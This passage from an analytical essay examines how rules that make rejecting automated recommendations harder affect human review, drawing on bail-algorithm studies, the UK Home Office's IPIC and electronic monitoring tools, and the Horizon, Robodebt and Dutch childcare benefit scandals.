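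A court with judges like these has good reason to ask them to explain their overrides. Since the judges differed mainly in how they used facts outside the algorithm, an auditor could ask which fact led to an override and whether it is related to the risk. If a judge cited the fact that a defendant lives out of state, the auditor would have reason to look more closely. The court could also use its findings to train judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider what a defendant can afford before they set money bail.

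The same evidence is a reason not to cap the override rate. The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for similar defendants. A cap would restrict both groups alike, preventing good overrides as well as bad ones. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study, however, a high override rate was associated with worse results, so managers need evidence from their own workplace before treating a high rate as a warning.

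The court also could not easily identify its weakest judges. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well a particular judge performed. The 90 per cent figure describes the judges as a group. An office with six reviewers and a few dozen overrides each would have far less evidence, so a ranking of its staff would mostly reflect luck.

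An audit based on later events would also cover only about half of the overrides. In every hundred cases, these judges detained about ten people against a recommendation to release and released about nine against a recommendation to detain. Only the releases could lead to visible failures, so a court that counted those failures would encourage its judges to detain more people.

Even if judges make poor decisions when they override an algorithm, they may also be wrong to accept some of its recommendations. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions as a whole with the algorithm's, so their results do not show how often judges accepted a recommendation that they had enough information to reject. These judges followed 82 per cent of recommendations, and any of the algorithm's errors that they missed are among those cases.

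## Records of systems in use

The UK Home Office applies a rule very like the caseworker's. Its immigration enforcement staff use a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which searches the records of people who may be liable to detention or removal and recommends the next step in their cases. Officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. In most parts of the system, they also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

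Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from training manuals and other internal documents that campaigners and lawyers obtained under freedom of information law. The fullest account is Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group to the UK's data protection regulator. The Home Office blacked out many passages in the documents, so the group had to infer some of the tool's uses.

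IPIC does not learn from data. Staff write "business rules" that include or exclude records with certain features, and the tool turns the matches into a list of recommendations. The Home Office piloted three sets of rules in 2016 and has added others since. Privacy International identified six sets:

- preparing people for removal
- people whose applications to the EU Settlement Scheme failed
- online reporting by people on immigration bail
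- action at reporting centres, which can include detention
- tracing people who have absconded
- referrals to other public bodies, which can lead the health service to charge someone for past treatment

### What it takes to reject a recommendation

Under the rules for removals, an official can accept a recommendation without explanation, but to reject one must choose from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". The only option the Home Office left legible is "reason not listed". A box for further comments is optional. An official who rejects a recommendation must also update the main casework databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. Officials can put a case on hold for a short time, for example to ask a manager, but must give a reason for that too.

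Choosing from a menu takes much less work than the written reasons and supervisor's review in the benefits office. It could still discourage objections, since *Bias in the Loop* found that people objected less often when doing so meant typing in a correct figure. Privacy International's 2024 article *Automating the hostile environment* asked what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them is so much less work.

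Accepting may not be less work, though. An official who accepts a recommendation for online reporting must then set the person up on that system, because IPIC doesn't do it. Somebody would have to time both tasks to learn which takes longer, and the answer probably differs between the six sets of rules.

According to the manuals, the reasons officials give for rejections help staff find faults in the rules or the data. This is sensible, because each rejection points to a case where an official thinks the tool went wrong. But the staff who maintain the rules learn this way only about errors that an official noticed and chose to reject. If the menu and the database updates discourage some rejections, staff also receive fewer of the reports the menu is meant to collect.

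The time limits vary more than the duty to explain, which applies to all six sets.

| IPIC rules | Time to change an acceptance | Time to change a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 5 days | 20 days |
| Online reporting | 5 days | 20 days |
| Reporting centres | 5 days | 20 days |
| Tracing absconders | 5 days | 20 days |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme cases | Until the next weekly batch | Until the next weekly batch |
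| Referrals to other bodies | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the first four sets, an official who accepts a recommendation by mistake has five days to notice. If he rejects one, he or his manager has 20 days to reconsider. The manual for online reporting tells officials to change an acceptance only if they made a mistake, but gives no guidance on when to reverse a rejection.

A longer period for second thoughts places no burden on the official by itself, so it is a weaker form of unequal scrutiny than the duty to explain. There may also be a practical reason for it, since colleagues need to act on an accepted recommendation, whereas a rejected one can wait harmlessly on a list. But the Home Office uses equal periods for the failed EU Settlement Scheme cases, so the gap is avoidable.

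The rules for referrals add another pressure. Managers check samples of both acceptances and rejections and can reverse either. The training materials also tell them to inform the team that maintains the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", with no visible definition of "too many". This could be a way to catch faulty rules, since a sudden run of rejections is a good sign of one, but an official who knows that rejections can trigger a report may also hesitate to add to them. Privacy International describes no similar instruction about too many acceptances, even though those could equally indicate a problem.

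### The Home Office's reply

In 2024, Privacy International asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to overturn some of the redactions. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reproduces the Home Office's explanation that it has no targets for how many recommendations officials accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject any they consider inappropriate. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter it in the main casework system for the action to happen. The Home Office also checks the data and rules every year by examining a random sample.

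The lack of targets matters, but it doesn't resolve the objection that only rejections need a reason. Officials may also still have to close a certain number of cases a day. Privacy International's 2024 article refers to "punishing targets" but gives no evidence of them.

The manuals partly support the claim about encouragement. The manuals for online reporting tell officials to accept a recommendation only if they think it appropriate, and the manuals for removals tell them to consult the main databases first. Privacy International found no guidance on how to review recommendations at the reporting centres, where they can concern detention.

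After an IPIC recommendation is accepted, someone must still enter the action. This extra step is a safeguard if that person reviews the case again, but if they just copy the recommendation, it adds work without adding scrutiny.

The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of the tool and let the department keep the redactions. But he was deciding whether publication would help people evade immigration controls. He did not examine whether officials review recommendations properly, and the user guides he relied on could show only what the Home Office tells officials to do.

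Privacy International raised that question in its complaint of 18 August 2025, arguing that the two differences between accepting and rejecting are "design nudges" towards acceptance, and that some of the human review is too thin to meet the legal requirements. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group says it wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using the tools, or at least to bring them within the law.

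Privacy International's complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about the UK's automated immigration tools still appears to be undecided. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating, and Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in 2026, but over a different system.

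IPIC still seems to be in use. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a Guardian report, the campaign group Open Rights Group includes IPIC in its account of the department's tools. The Home Office responded that its AI tools don't replace human decisions and that it plans to publish updated performance results.

### Extra approval for the lenient decision

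The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used to help decide how to track foreign offenders on immigration bail. Officials must review each person's GPS monitoring every three months. The tool gives a "red" recommendation to keep the person's ankle tag, or a "green" one to replace it with a handheld tracker that scans their fingerprint several times a day.

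An official can accept or reject either recommendation, but a more senior officer must approve any decision to remove the ankle tag and can send the case back. The manuals mention quality checks for decisions to keep the tag on, but Privacy International could not tell whether these checks apply to every case.

Under this rule, an official needs the same approval to be lenient whether he is following a green recommendation or overriding a red one. The rule therefore encourages him to agree with the tool when it recommends the tag and to disagree when it recommends the handheld device. As in the court example, these effects could cancel out in the total override rate, so the Home Office would have to count overrides of red and green recommendations separately to detect them.

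An override rate for this tool would also miss some disagreement, because the official enters some of the information that the recommendation is based on. He records whether the person has a medical problem or other vulnerability, whether the evidence for it is good enough, and whether another risk is serious enough to justify keeping the tag. An official who expects to disagree can answer these questions so that the tool recommends what he already wants, and when he accepts the recommendation, the log records agreement.

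Officials have little room to disagree with the tool on other parts of the decision. The tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must spend on each device. In one example from the Home Office's bail policy, someone with a six-year sentence would spend at least 12 months with an ankle tag and 30 months with a handheld device. Privacy International found no sign that officials review the score. The tool also cannot recommend ending tracking. If a person should have no device, both red and green are wrong, and an official who correctly rejects one might still choose the other.

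The Home Office began using the tool in November 2022. It told campaigners that it stopped in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved effort. In May 2024, it sent a law firm a letter describing the use of such a tool in one client's review, which Privacy International treats as contradicting what campaigners were told. The date of that review is redacted in the published account, so the letter alone doesn't prove that the tool was still in use in 2024.

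### Errors that staff could not report

The 2026 reprimand concerned Helios, a system that lets border officers search watchlists. Unlike IPIC, Helios doesn't recommend actions, but its history shows that few objections don't necessarily mean few errors.

Before October 2024, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, Helios replaced that arrangement without providing a proper way to report mistakes. Only the organisation that owned a record could correct it. Staff who reported an error were told to leave out personal information, which made the record almost impossible to identify. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

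The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form on 25 October 2025. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. These figures don't show how fast new errors appeared, because they probably include a backlog and several reports may concern the same record. But there were very few formal reports in the summer of 2025, when thousands of incorrect records were probably already in the system.

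The Home Office doesn't tell people that IPIC has processed their records, according to Privacy International. Someone the tool wrongly selects may therefore challenge what the official does next without knowing that the tool had made a recommendation. People on a watchlist, by contrast, can learn that something is wrong when an officer stops them at the border.

### The smallest possible number of missed errors

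An override rate is much more informative when the organisation also knows how often its system is wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers reject 100. Even if all 100 rejections were correct, reviewers accepted 400 wrong recommendations, so at least 4 per cent of all cases are missed errors.

In general, let E be the share of recommendations that are wrong, O the override rate, and M the share of all cases that are missed errors. Reviewers cannot have rejected more wrong recommendations than they rejected in total, so

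M ≥ E − O.

If O is larger than E, the formula gives a negative number, and the smallest possible value of M is zero. The result follows from counting and needs no assumption about why reviewers accept or reject.

The true figure is usually higher, because some overrides are mistakes. If a share q of the overrides correctly rejected a wrong recommendation, then

M = E − q × O.

With the same 500 wrong recommendations and 100 overrides, the possibilities are as follows.

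| Overrides that rejected a wrong recommendation | Missed errors | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 400 (4%) | 0 |
| 50 of 100 | 450 (4.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| 0 of 100 | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) |

At best, the reviewers catch one error in five. An organisation could conclude from these two figures, without examining any reviewer's conduct, that human review leaves most of its system's errors in place.

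The same reasoning gives a minimum rate of needless overrides. If a system is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time and reviewers reject 1 per cent of its recommendations, they must be rejecting correct recommendations in at least 0.8 per cent of cases. An override rate of 1 per cent can therefore be far too low or too high, depending on the system's error rate, so a low override rate alone does not show whether reviewers are doing their job.

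The formula can show that review is failing, but not that it works, because people can override advice often and still miss errors. In the experiment with used-car prices, participants overrode the advice more often than it was wrong, so the formula gives a minimum of zero missed errors. They actually missed errors in 15.3 per cent of all decisions.

Applying it to the Home Office would require figures that the department's manuals don't contain. The department carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews of GPS monitoring between 22 May and 14 August 2023, and says it used the review tool in every one. If, to use invented percentages, the tool had been wrong in 5 per cent of these reviews and officials had rejected 1 per cent of its recommendations, there would have been about 88 wrong recommendations and 18 overrides, so officials would have accepted at least 70 wrong recommendations in 12 weeks.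 The real percentages could be much better or worse.

The annual check of IPIC might provide the error rate E, but only if staff check whether each recommendation made sense for the person concerned, not just whether the software applied each rule as written. The software can apply a rule correctly and still select someone whose record is out of date. The check would also have to cover both the recommendations that officials accepted and the ones they rejected.

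Even a proper sample leaves some uncertainty. If staff examined 400 recommendations at random and found 20 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 5 per cent, but the true rate could reasonably be from about 3 to 8 per cent. If reviewers overrode 1 per cent of recommendations, they would have missed errors in at least 2 to 7 per cent of cases. That estimate would be precise enough to show that reviewers were letting errors through, but not to compare this year's reviewers with last year's.

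### Why the records don't reveal the cause

Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a month and reject 20.

| | Wrong recommendations | What reviewers do | Rejected | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 20 | Read every file and reject every error | 20 | 0 |
| Second office | 100 | Read one file in five and reject every error they find | 20 | 80 |
| Third office | 100 | Read every file, but reject only the worst errors because each rejection takes so long | 20 | 80 |

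All three logs show an override rate of 2 per cent. The first office has a good system. Reviewers in the second may be too busy to read more files, or may trust the system too much to think they need to. The rule about rejections causes the missed errors only in the third office. A shorter form would help that office but not the second, which needs more staff or better training.

An investigator who knew the error rate could tell the first office from the other two, but not the second from the third, because those two have and miss the same number of errors. The investigator would also need to know whether reviewers opened the files. Even that would be incomplete evidence, since reviewers can also stop opening files because rejections are troublesome.

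For some of IPIC's rules, managers can filter recommendations by age, nationality or reporting date before officials see them. If a manager selects a group with unusually simple cases, officials will reject a smaller share of recommendations even if neither they nor the tool has changed.

All six sets of rules require officials to explain rejections, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of that requirement. The comparison might show something about the effect of time limits, because the EU Settlement Scheme rules set the same limit for acceptances and rejections. But officials in that scheme also deal with different people and decisions, so any difference in their rejection rates could have another cause.

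The Home Office's records could support a better test. IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years, along with whether an official accepted or rejected it and the date of any change. Privacy International found that the Home Office had introduced some features at different times. If it added the duty to explain to an existing set of rules, an analyst could compare rejections just before and after that date, as Albright did with the Kentucky law. A sharp fall would suggest that the duty discouraged officials from rejecting recommendations, provided the caseload and the rules stayed the same. The analyst would still need to know whether the rejections that no longer occurred would have been right.

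The dates could also show how often officials turn rejections into acceptances between the sixth and twentieth day, and so whether the longer limit for changing rejections matters. If they almost never do, that part of the complaint concerns a rule with little practical effect.

Checking which decisions were right would be harder, because IPIC keeps only the recommendation and deletes the other personal data. An auditor would have to reconstruct the facts from the main casework databases, where later updates may have replaced what the official saw.

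## Inquiries into government and Post Office systems that wrongly accused people

The Home Office's records could show how often officials rejected IPIC's recommendations, but not what happened to anyone who said the tool itself was faulty. Courts and public inquiries can sometimes find this out, because they can make an organisation hand over its emails and can question the people who wrote them. They have done so for the British Post Office's accounting system, Australia's recovery of welfare debts, and the Netherlands' withdrawal of childcare benefits. In all three cases, a public body demanded money from people who often owed nothing, and continued after someone had warned that the demands were unsound.

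None of these bodies used exactly the caseworker's rule. The people who objected were mostly the accused, along with a few lawyers, tribunal members and junior staff. But they faced a harsher version of the caseworker's problem, because they could accept a debt without explanation but needed proof to dispute it.

### Shortfalls that postmasters couldn't dispute

Postmasters run local branches of the Post Office, often inside their own shops. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, a till and accounting system, in every branch. Horizon recorded each transaction and worked out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, which lasted a week at first and later four or five weeks, the postmaster compared those amounts with what the branch actually held. If it held less, the branch had a shortfall.

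A shortfall can come from theft, a miscount or a software error. Horizon had no function for disputing its figures, according to *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal's judgment on appeals by 42 convicted postmasters and branch staff. A postmaster could ring a helpline, but she couldn't begin the next trading period until she had declared her accounts complete. The Post Office also required her to make up the shortfall from her own money or her future pay. Even if she challenged the shortfall through the helpline, the Post Office treated it as an undisputed debt.

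In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in a High Court case brought by about 555 postmasters. An appendix to his judgment, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists faults under 29 headings, and he found evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect on branch accounts. The "Callendar Square" bug affected branches from 2000 to 2010. A group of faults called "recovery issues" lasted from 2010 to 2018, and another heading covers faults introduced by earlier repairs. Fraser called the first version of Horizon "not remotely robust" and its 2010 replacement only slightly better.

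One witness, a postmaster named Latif, had trained other postmasters for the Post Office. He told Fraser that he had followed the usual steps to move £2,000 from one terminal to another and that the money had disappeared from the accounts. The Post Office's witness replied that this could not have happened, but Fraser believed Latif.

Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a record of every keystroke in every branch. This record could have settled such disputes, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see it. But getting it took time and money, so the Post Office relied on summary data that Fraser found confusing and sometimes wrong. He accepted that the full record wasn't needed for every routine correction, but he could think of no sensible reason not to consult it when a postmaster disputed a loss. Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the postmaster's knowledge, and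 a transaction it inserted would look like the postmaster's own.

### What the Post Office did with warnings

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could create false losses and gains. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. The table combines these findings with those of the courts.

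| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1999 launch | Fujitsu employees discover that Horizon can produce false figures | The launch goes ahead |
| 2001 | Postmasters report sales that never took place, and Royal Mail's own engineers see some appear | Fujitsu blames the people using the system |
| 2009 | Two MPs send constituents' complaints to a minister, who forwards them to the Post Office's managing director | An internal report in 2010 argues against an independent review |
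| From 2012 | Second Sight, a firm the Post Office has hired, finds that Horizon could be flawed from a user's point of view | The Post Office continues to call Horizon robust |
| 2013 | A postmaster reports a cheque that never existed and talks of going to his MP | A senior official replies that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things" |

Two documents from 2010 show how managers thought about such warnings. The first is a note for a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office about a bug that was affecting around 40 branches. Their accounts appeared to balance when they might really have had a loss or a gain. The note set out three possible solutions, each with a risk:

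- change the figures in the branches, which could lead to questions about tampering
- correct the accounts through the normal process, which could show branches that Horizon can lose data
- leave the branches' figures alone and write off the loss, although some branches might be due money

The note added that news of the bug could affect court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". Fraser concluded that both organisations wanted to keep the information to themselves so that the Post Office could go on vouching for Horizon.

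Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote the second document in August 2010. He considered an independent review because it might reassure others, not because he doubted Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. He also warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal might question past convictions.

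Ismay described a real drawback for the Post Office. It brought its own prosecutions and recovered money based on Horizon's figures, so an employee who asked for a review also put those cases at risk. It is reasonable to infer that this discouraged people from asking, though both documents discuss the consequences for the organisation, not the treatment of an employee who spoke up.

The consequences for postmasters are much clearer. They had to pay the shortfall anyway, and understood that the Post Office could dismiss them if they did not. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, summarised their argument that they had no reason to report problems, because the Post Office would not investigate properly and would hold them liable regardless. Some signed false accounts to hide a shortfall they could not pay, and the Post Office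 prosecuted them for it. Every postmaster who paid or hid a shortfall also made Horizon look more accurate than it was, much as the caseworker does for his agency's software when he approves its decisions without comment.

Ignoring the warnings cost the Post Office little for many years, because postmasters bore the losses. The High Court claimants put their losses at about £18 million, or roughly £32,000 each. The public paid for redress much later, and by 30 September 2026 the government's schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Post Office had also spent more than £100 million fighting postmasters in court, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports.

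Any consequences for individual officials have been even slower to come. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed 12 suspects under caution and did not expect to have files ready for charging decisions before late 2027. The official who had "enough on" in 2013 could hardly have foreseen any of this, but an investigation would have added to his workload that week.

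The inquiry's account is still incomplete because Williams left most of the evidence about who knew what to five later volumes. In July 2026 he wrote that he was still some months from finishing them, partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The volumes had not appeared when Rowe wrote her report later that year. The inquiry has no power to decide whether anybody committed a crime or owes damages.

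### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common law principle that has existed in its current form for more than two decades. Previously, a 1984 statute required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, the year Horizon's launch began.

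In a trial over a shortfall, the prosecutor produced Horizon's figures, and the court could presume they were right. The prosecutor had to prove that Horizon had been working only if the postmaster could point to some evidence of a fault. But the evidence she needed was in Fujitsu's fault logs, and the Court of Appeal knew of no case before the High Court litigation in which the Post Office had disclosed them.

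According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office summary* (2021), the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", because it treated a figure from the unreliable Horizon system as a certain loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. In a longer extract from the ruling, included in the Court of Appeal's *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited*, the judges observe that each successful prosecution seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

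In 2010, Ismay mistakenly cited the record of prosecutions to support the view that postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. If defendants cannot obtain evidence of a fault, courts will convict them at much the same rate whether or not the system is reliable, so even a large number of convictions is almost no evidence of its reliability.

The court blamed the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure and did not attribute the convictions to the presumption that computers work properly. The presumption plausibly contributed, but that is an inference. It removed one reason for prosecutors to ask a computer's supplier about known faults, because they no longer had to prove that the computer worked. It may also have influenced the many defendants who pleaded guilty and never had a trial. The old requirement to prove that the computer worked might not have protected them, though,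 because a witness who knew the computer could satisfy it by testifying that it worked, and the Post Office was willing to vouch for Horizon.

Campaigners and some lawyers want to change the rule. Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the Law Commission went wrong in the 1990s by reasoning from simple breath-testing devices. Such a device does one job, whereas Horizon linked thousands of branches and its suppliers kept altering it. There is still a case for some kind of presumption, because courts handle bank records, phone records and breath tests every day, and proving each machine sound would take a great deal of time and reveal very few errors.

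The presumption that computers are reliable still appears to be in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it between January and April 2025. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment to a government bill that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence, as its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) explains. But Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords complaining on 10 March that the "absurdity" of the presumption remained. He asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of procedure for criminal and civil courts, which could change how judges handle such evidence without a new statute.

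### Robodebt

Australia pays most welfare benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office holds employers' figures for a year or another long period. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If people didn't provide their earnings for each fortnight, the department spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and recalculated their benefits from the average.

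Suppose, in a simplified version of the rules, that a full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and a claimant loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual pay is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that average, she was entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight, so the department would demand 13 × 450 = A$5,850 from her, even though she owes nothing.

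Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same rules, a man who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should receive A$450 and then A$500. His average is A$100, so averaging would give him the full A$500 both times. No one received a letter about this kind of error or had a reason to complain about it.

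A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". The scheme was illegal because the law based each payment on the recipient's income in a particular fortnight, and an average could not show that income.

### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had identified this problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, they advised that debts calculated from averaged income might be unlawful. The 2015 Cabinet proposal, which promised savings of more than A$1 billion, nevertheless said that the scheme needed no new legislation.

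Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it, and announced in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, names them as Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services. Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that he knew of Social Services' position in 2014. Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

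The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. Holmes had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the later investigation attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The two findings are compatible, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

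In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave Social Services a second legal warning, a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked the firm to finalise it. The government obtained the Solicitor-General's opinion and stopped relying on averages alone only in 2019, after Deanna Amato had challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

Tribunals had also rejected the method. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-standing member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, and he made similar rulings later that year. The department did not appeal. Appeals would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. The first tier's social security rulings were private and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could accept a ruling in one person's case and continue to send the same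 demands to everyone else.

This arrangement made a correct objection very easy to ignore. When the department lost a case, it lost only that one debt, and other claimants never learned that the argument had succeeded. Holmes recommended that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions on significant points of law and that the departments set up a system to bring such decisions to senior staff's attention. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended later in 2017, though that alone doesn't show that his rulings were the reason.

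Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, also wrote to the head of the department in early 2017 to describe mistakes she had seen in the debts, but the averaging continued for more than two years. Her evidence suggests that junior staff could recognise the problem from ordinary files, though one officer's experience doesn't show how many colleagues saw it and kept quiet.

### Payslips from years ago

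Australian law required the department to establish that a debt existed, but in practice it left that work to the people who received the letters. They had to go online and confirm or correct their income, sometimes from more than five years earlier. If they had thrown away their payslips, or their old employer had closed, the department used its averaged income figure. In many such cases, the department had previously asked employers for payroll records, and it had the legal power to keep doing so.

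Robodebt saved money partly by not checking with employers. An officer who checks spends time on every case, including those where the claimant was overpaid, whereas a system that waits for objections spends time only on people who object. It also collects money from people who accept debts they don't owe. Holmes and Carney criticised this reversal of the burden of proof.

Claimants could lose money without having responded. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning.

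When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. In the settlement, it agreed to refund that money and pay another A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Michael West Media reports that the two officials whom the anti-corruption commission found corrupt did not face criminal charges because the commission decided not to refer them for prosecution.

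### The Dutch memo that advised compensation

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost. In the 2010s the tax administration paid the benefit in advance, checked claims afterwards and recovered the money from parents who could not justify their claims. Software had a smaller role here than in the other affairs. A scoring model selected some applications for staff to check, but CAF 11, the case that first exposed the problem, began with a team of officials looking for fraudulent childcare agencies. In 2014 the administration stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each parent had done something wrong.

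In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits branch of the administration, wrote a memo about these parents for her managers. She concluded that the branch had acted reprehensibly and advised it to compensate them, but her managers did not take the advice. In August the national ombudsman publicly recommended compensating the parents, and again the branch did not pay. Payments to the CAF 11 parents began only after an independent committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, recommended them in November 2019.

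Parliament did not learn of Palmen's memo until the autumn of 2020. By her own account, her managers excluded her from the matter after she wrote it. If so, she lost influence over the subject she understood best because of her warning. By setting the memo aside, the managers avoided an immediate expense and an admission of fault, and for more than two years nothing forced them to reconsider. Palmen's career later recovered, and in December 2024 she joined the government as the state secretary responsible for repairing the damage.

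Two parliamentary committees examined the affair. The first published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020 and concluded that the administration had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised ministers, the parliament that had passed the strict legislation, and the administrative courts that had upheld it for years. The government resigned the following month. The second committee studied Dutch policy against benefit fraud more widely and concluded in *Blind to People and the Law* (February 2024) that all three branches of the state had failed people and that the same thing could happen again.

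The burden of proof was especially heavy because parents had to show that they had paid their full share of the cost, and even a small gap in the proof could lose them the whole benefit. For example, a family might have received €9,000 towards a childcare bill of €12,000 and been able to prove payment of all but €400. A proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit by one thirtieth, or €300, but the administration would have demanded the whole €9,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019, when it changed its interpretation of the law.

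Those rulings mean the affair was not simply a case of ignored warnings, since an official who dismissed an objection in 2016 could cite the country's highest court on the subject. The first committee was right to share the blame between institutions, but this also makes it harder to say how much of the harm came from how the tax administration treated internal critics. Palmen's memo is stronger evidence on that question than the affair as a whole, because she warned about the treatment of a particular group and her managers had the authority to correct it.

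### Who held the evidence

All three organisations expected the accused to disprove a debt, but the evidence was in different places.

| | What the accused had to show | Who could get better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | That the money had never been missing | The Post Office, from Fujitsu's keystroke records and fault logs |
| Robodebt | What she had earned in each fortnight, often years before | The department, by asking her employer |
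| Dutch childcare benefit | That she had paid her full share of the cost | Often the parent herself, from her bank statements, though she might not know which payment the administration doubted |

Asking a claimant for proof can be fair. A parent is usually the best person to show what she paid for childcare, and a benefits agency could not function if it had to establish every fact itself. The Dutch rule did harm mainly through its penalty for small gaps in that proof. The demand for proof was less fair in the other two cases, because the organisation could have obtained the decisive records but chose not to, while the accused often could not obtain them. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia space shuttle disaster found a similar reversal of the burden of proof, in which engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

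### What inquiries leave out

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so these cases can't show how often an unequal burden of proof leads to disaster. Other organisations may have made it just as hard to object, but had systems that worked well enough that nobody noticed. Others may have ignored good warnings and been lucky. To estimate how much the burden of proof contributed, a researcher would need to compare organisations with similar systems but different rules, including those where nothing went wrong.

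Inquiries also rarely count the warnings that an organisation was right to dismiss. If 10,000 people each rang a helpline about a shortfall, and the software had caused 300 of the shortfalls, a manager who rejected every complaint would be right 97 per cent of the time. An inquiry would later hear mostly from the 300 people whose complaints were wrongly rejected, and the manager's emails about them would look inexcusable. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 Horizon convictions before it but upheld three, because it found that those cases had not depended on Horizon's figures.

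But the manager can check a complaint before deciding whether to believe it. The High Court claimants' losses averaged about £32,000. If a shortfall of that size had even a 3 per cent chance of coming from a software error, it would be worth spending up to about £970 to find out, and counting the harm of a wrongful conviction would justify spending more. A manager could have estimated all of this at the time, so the argument doesn't depend on hindsight.

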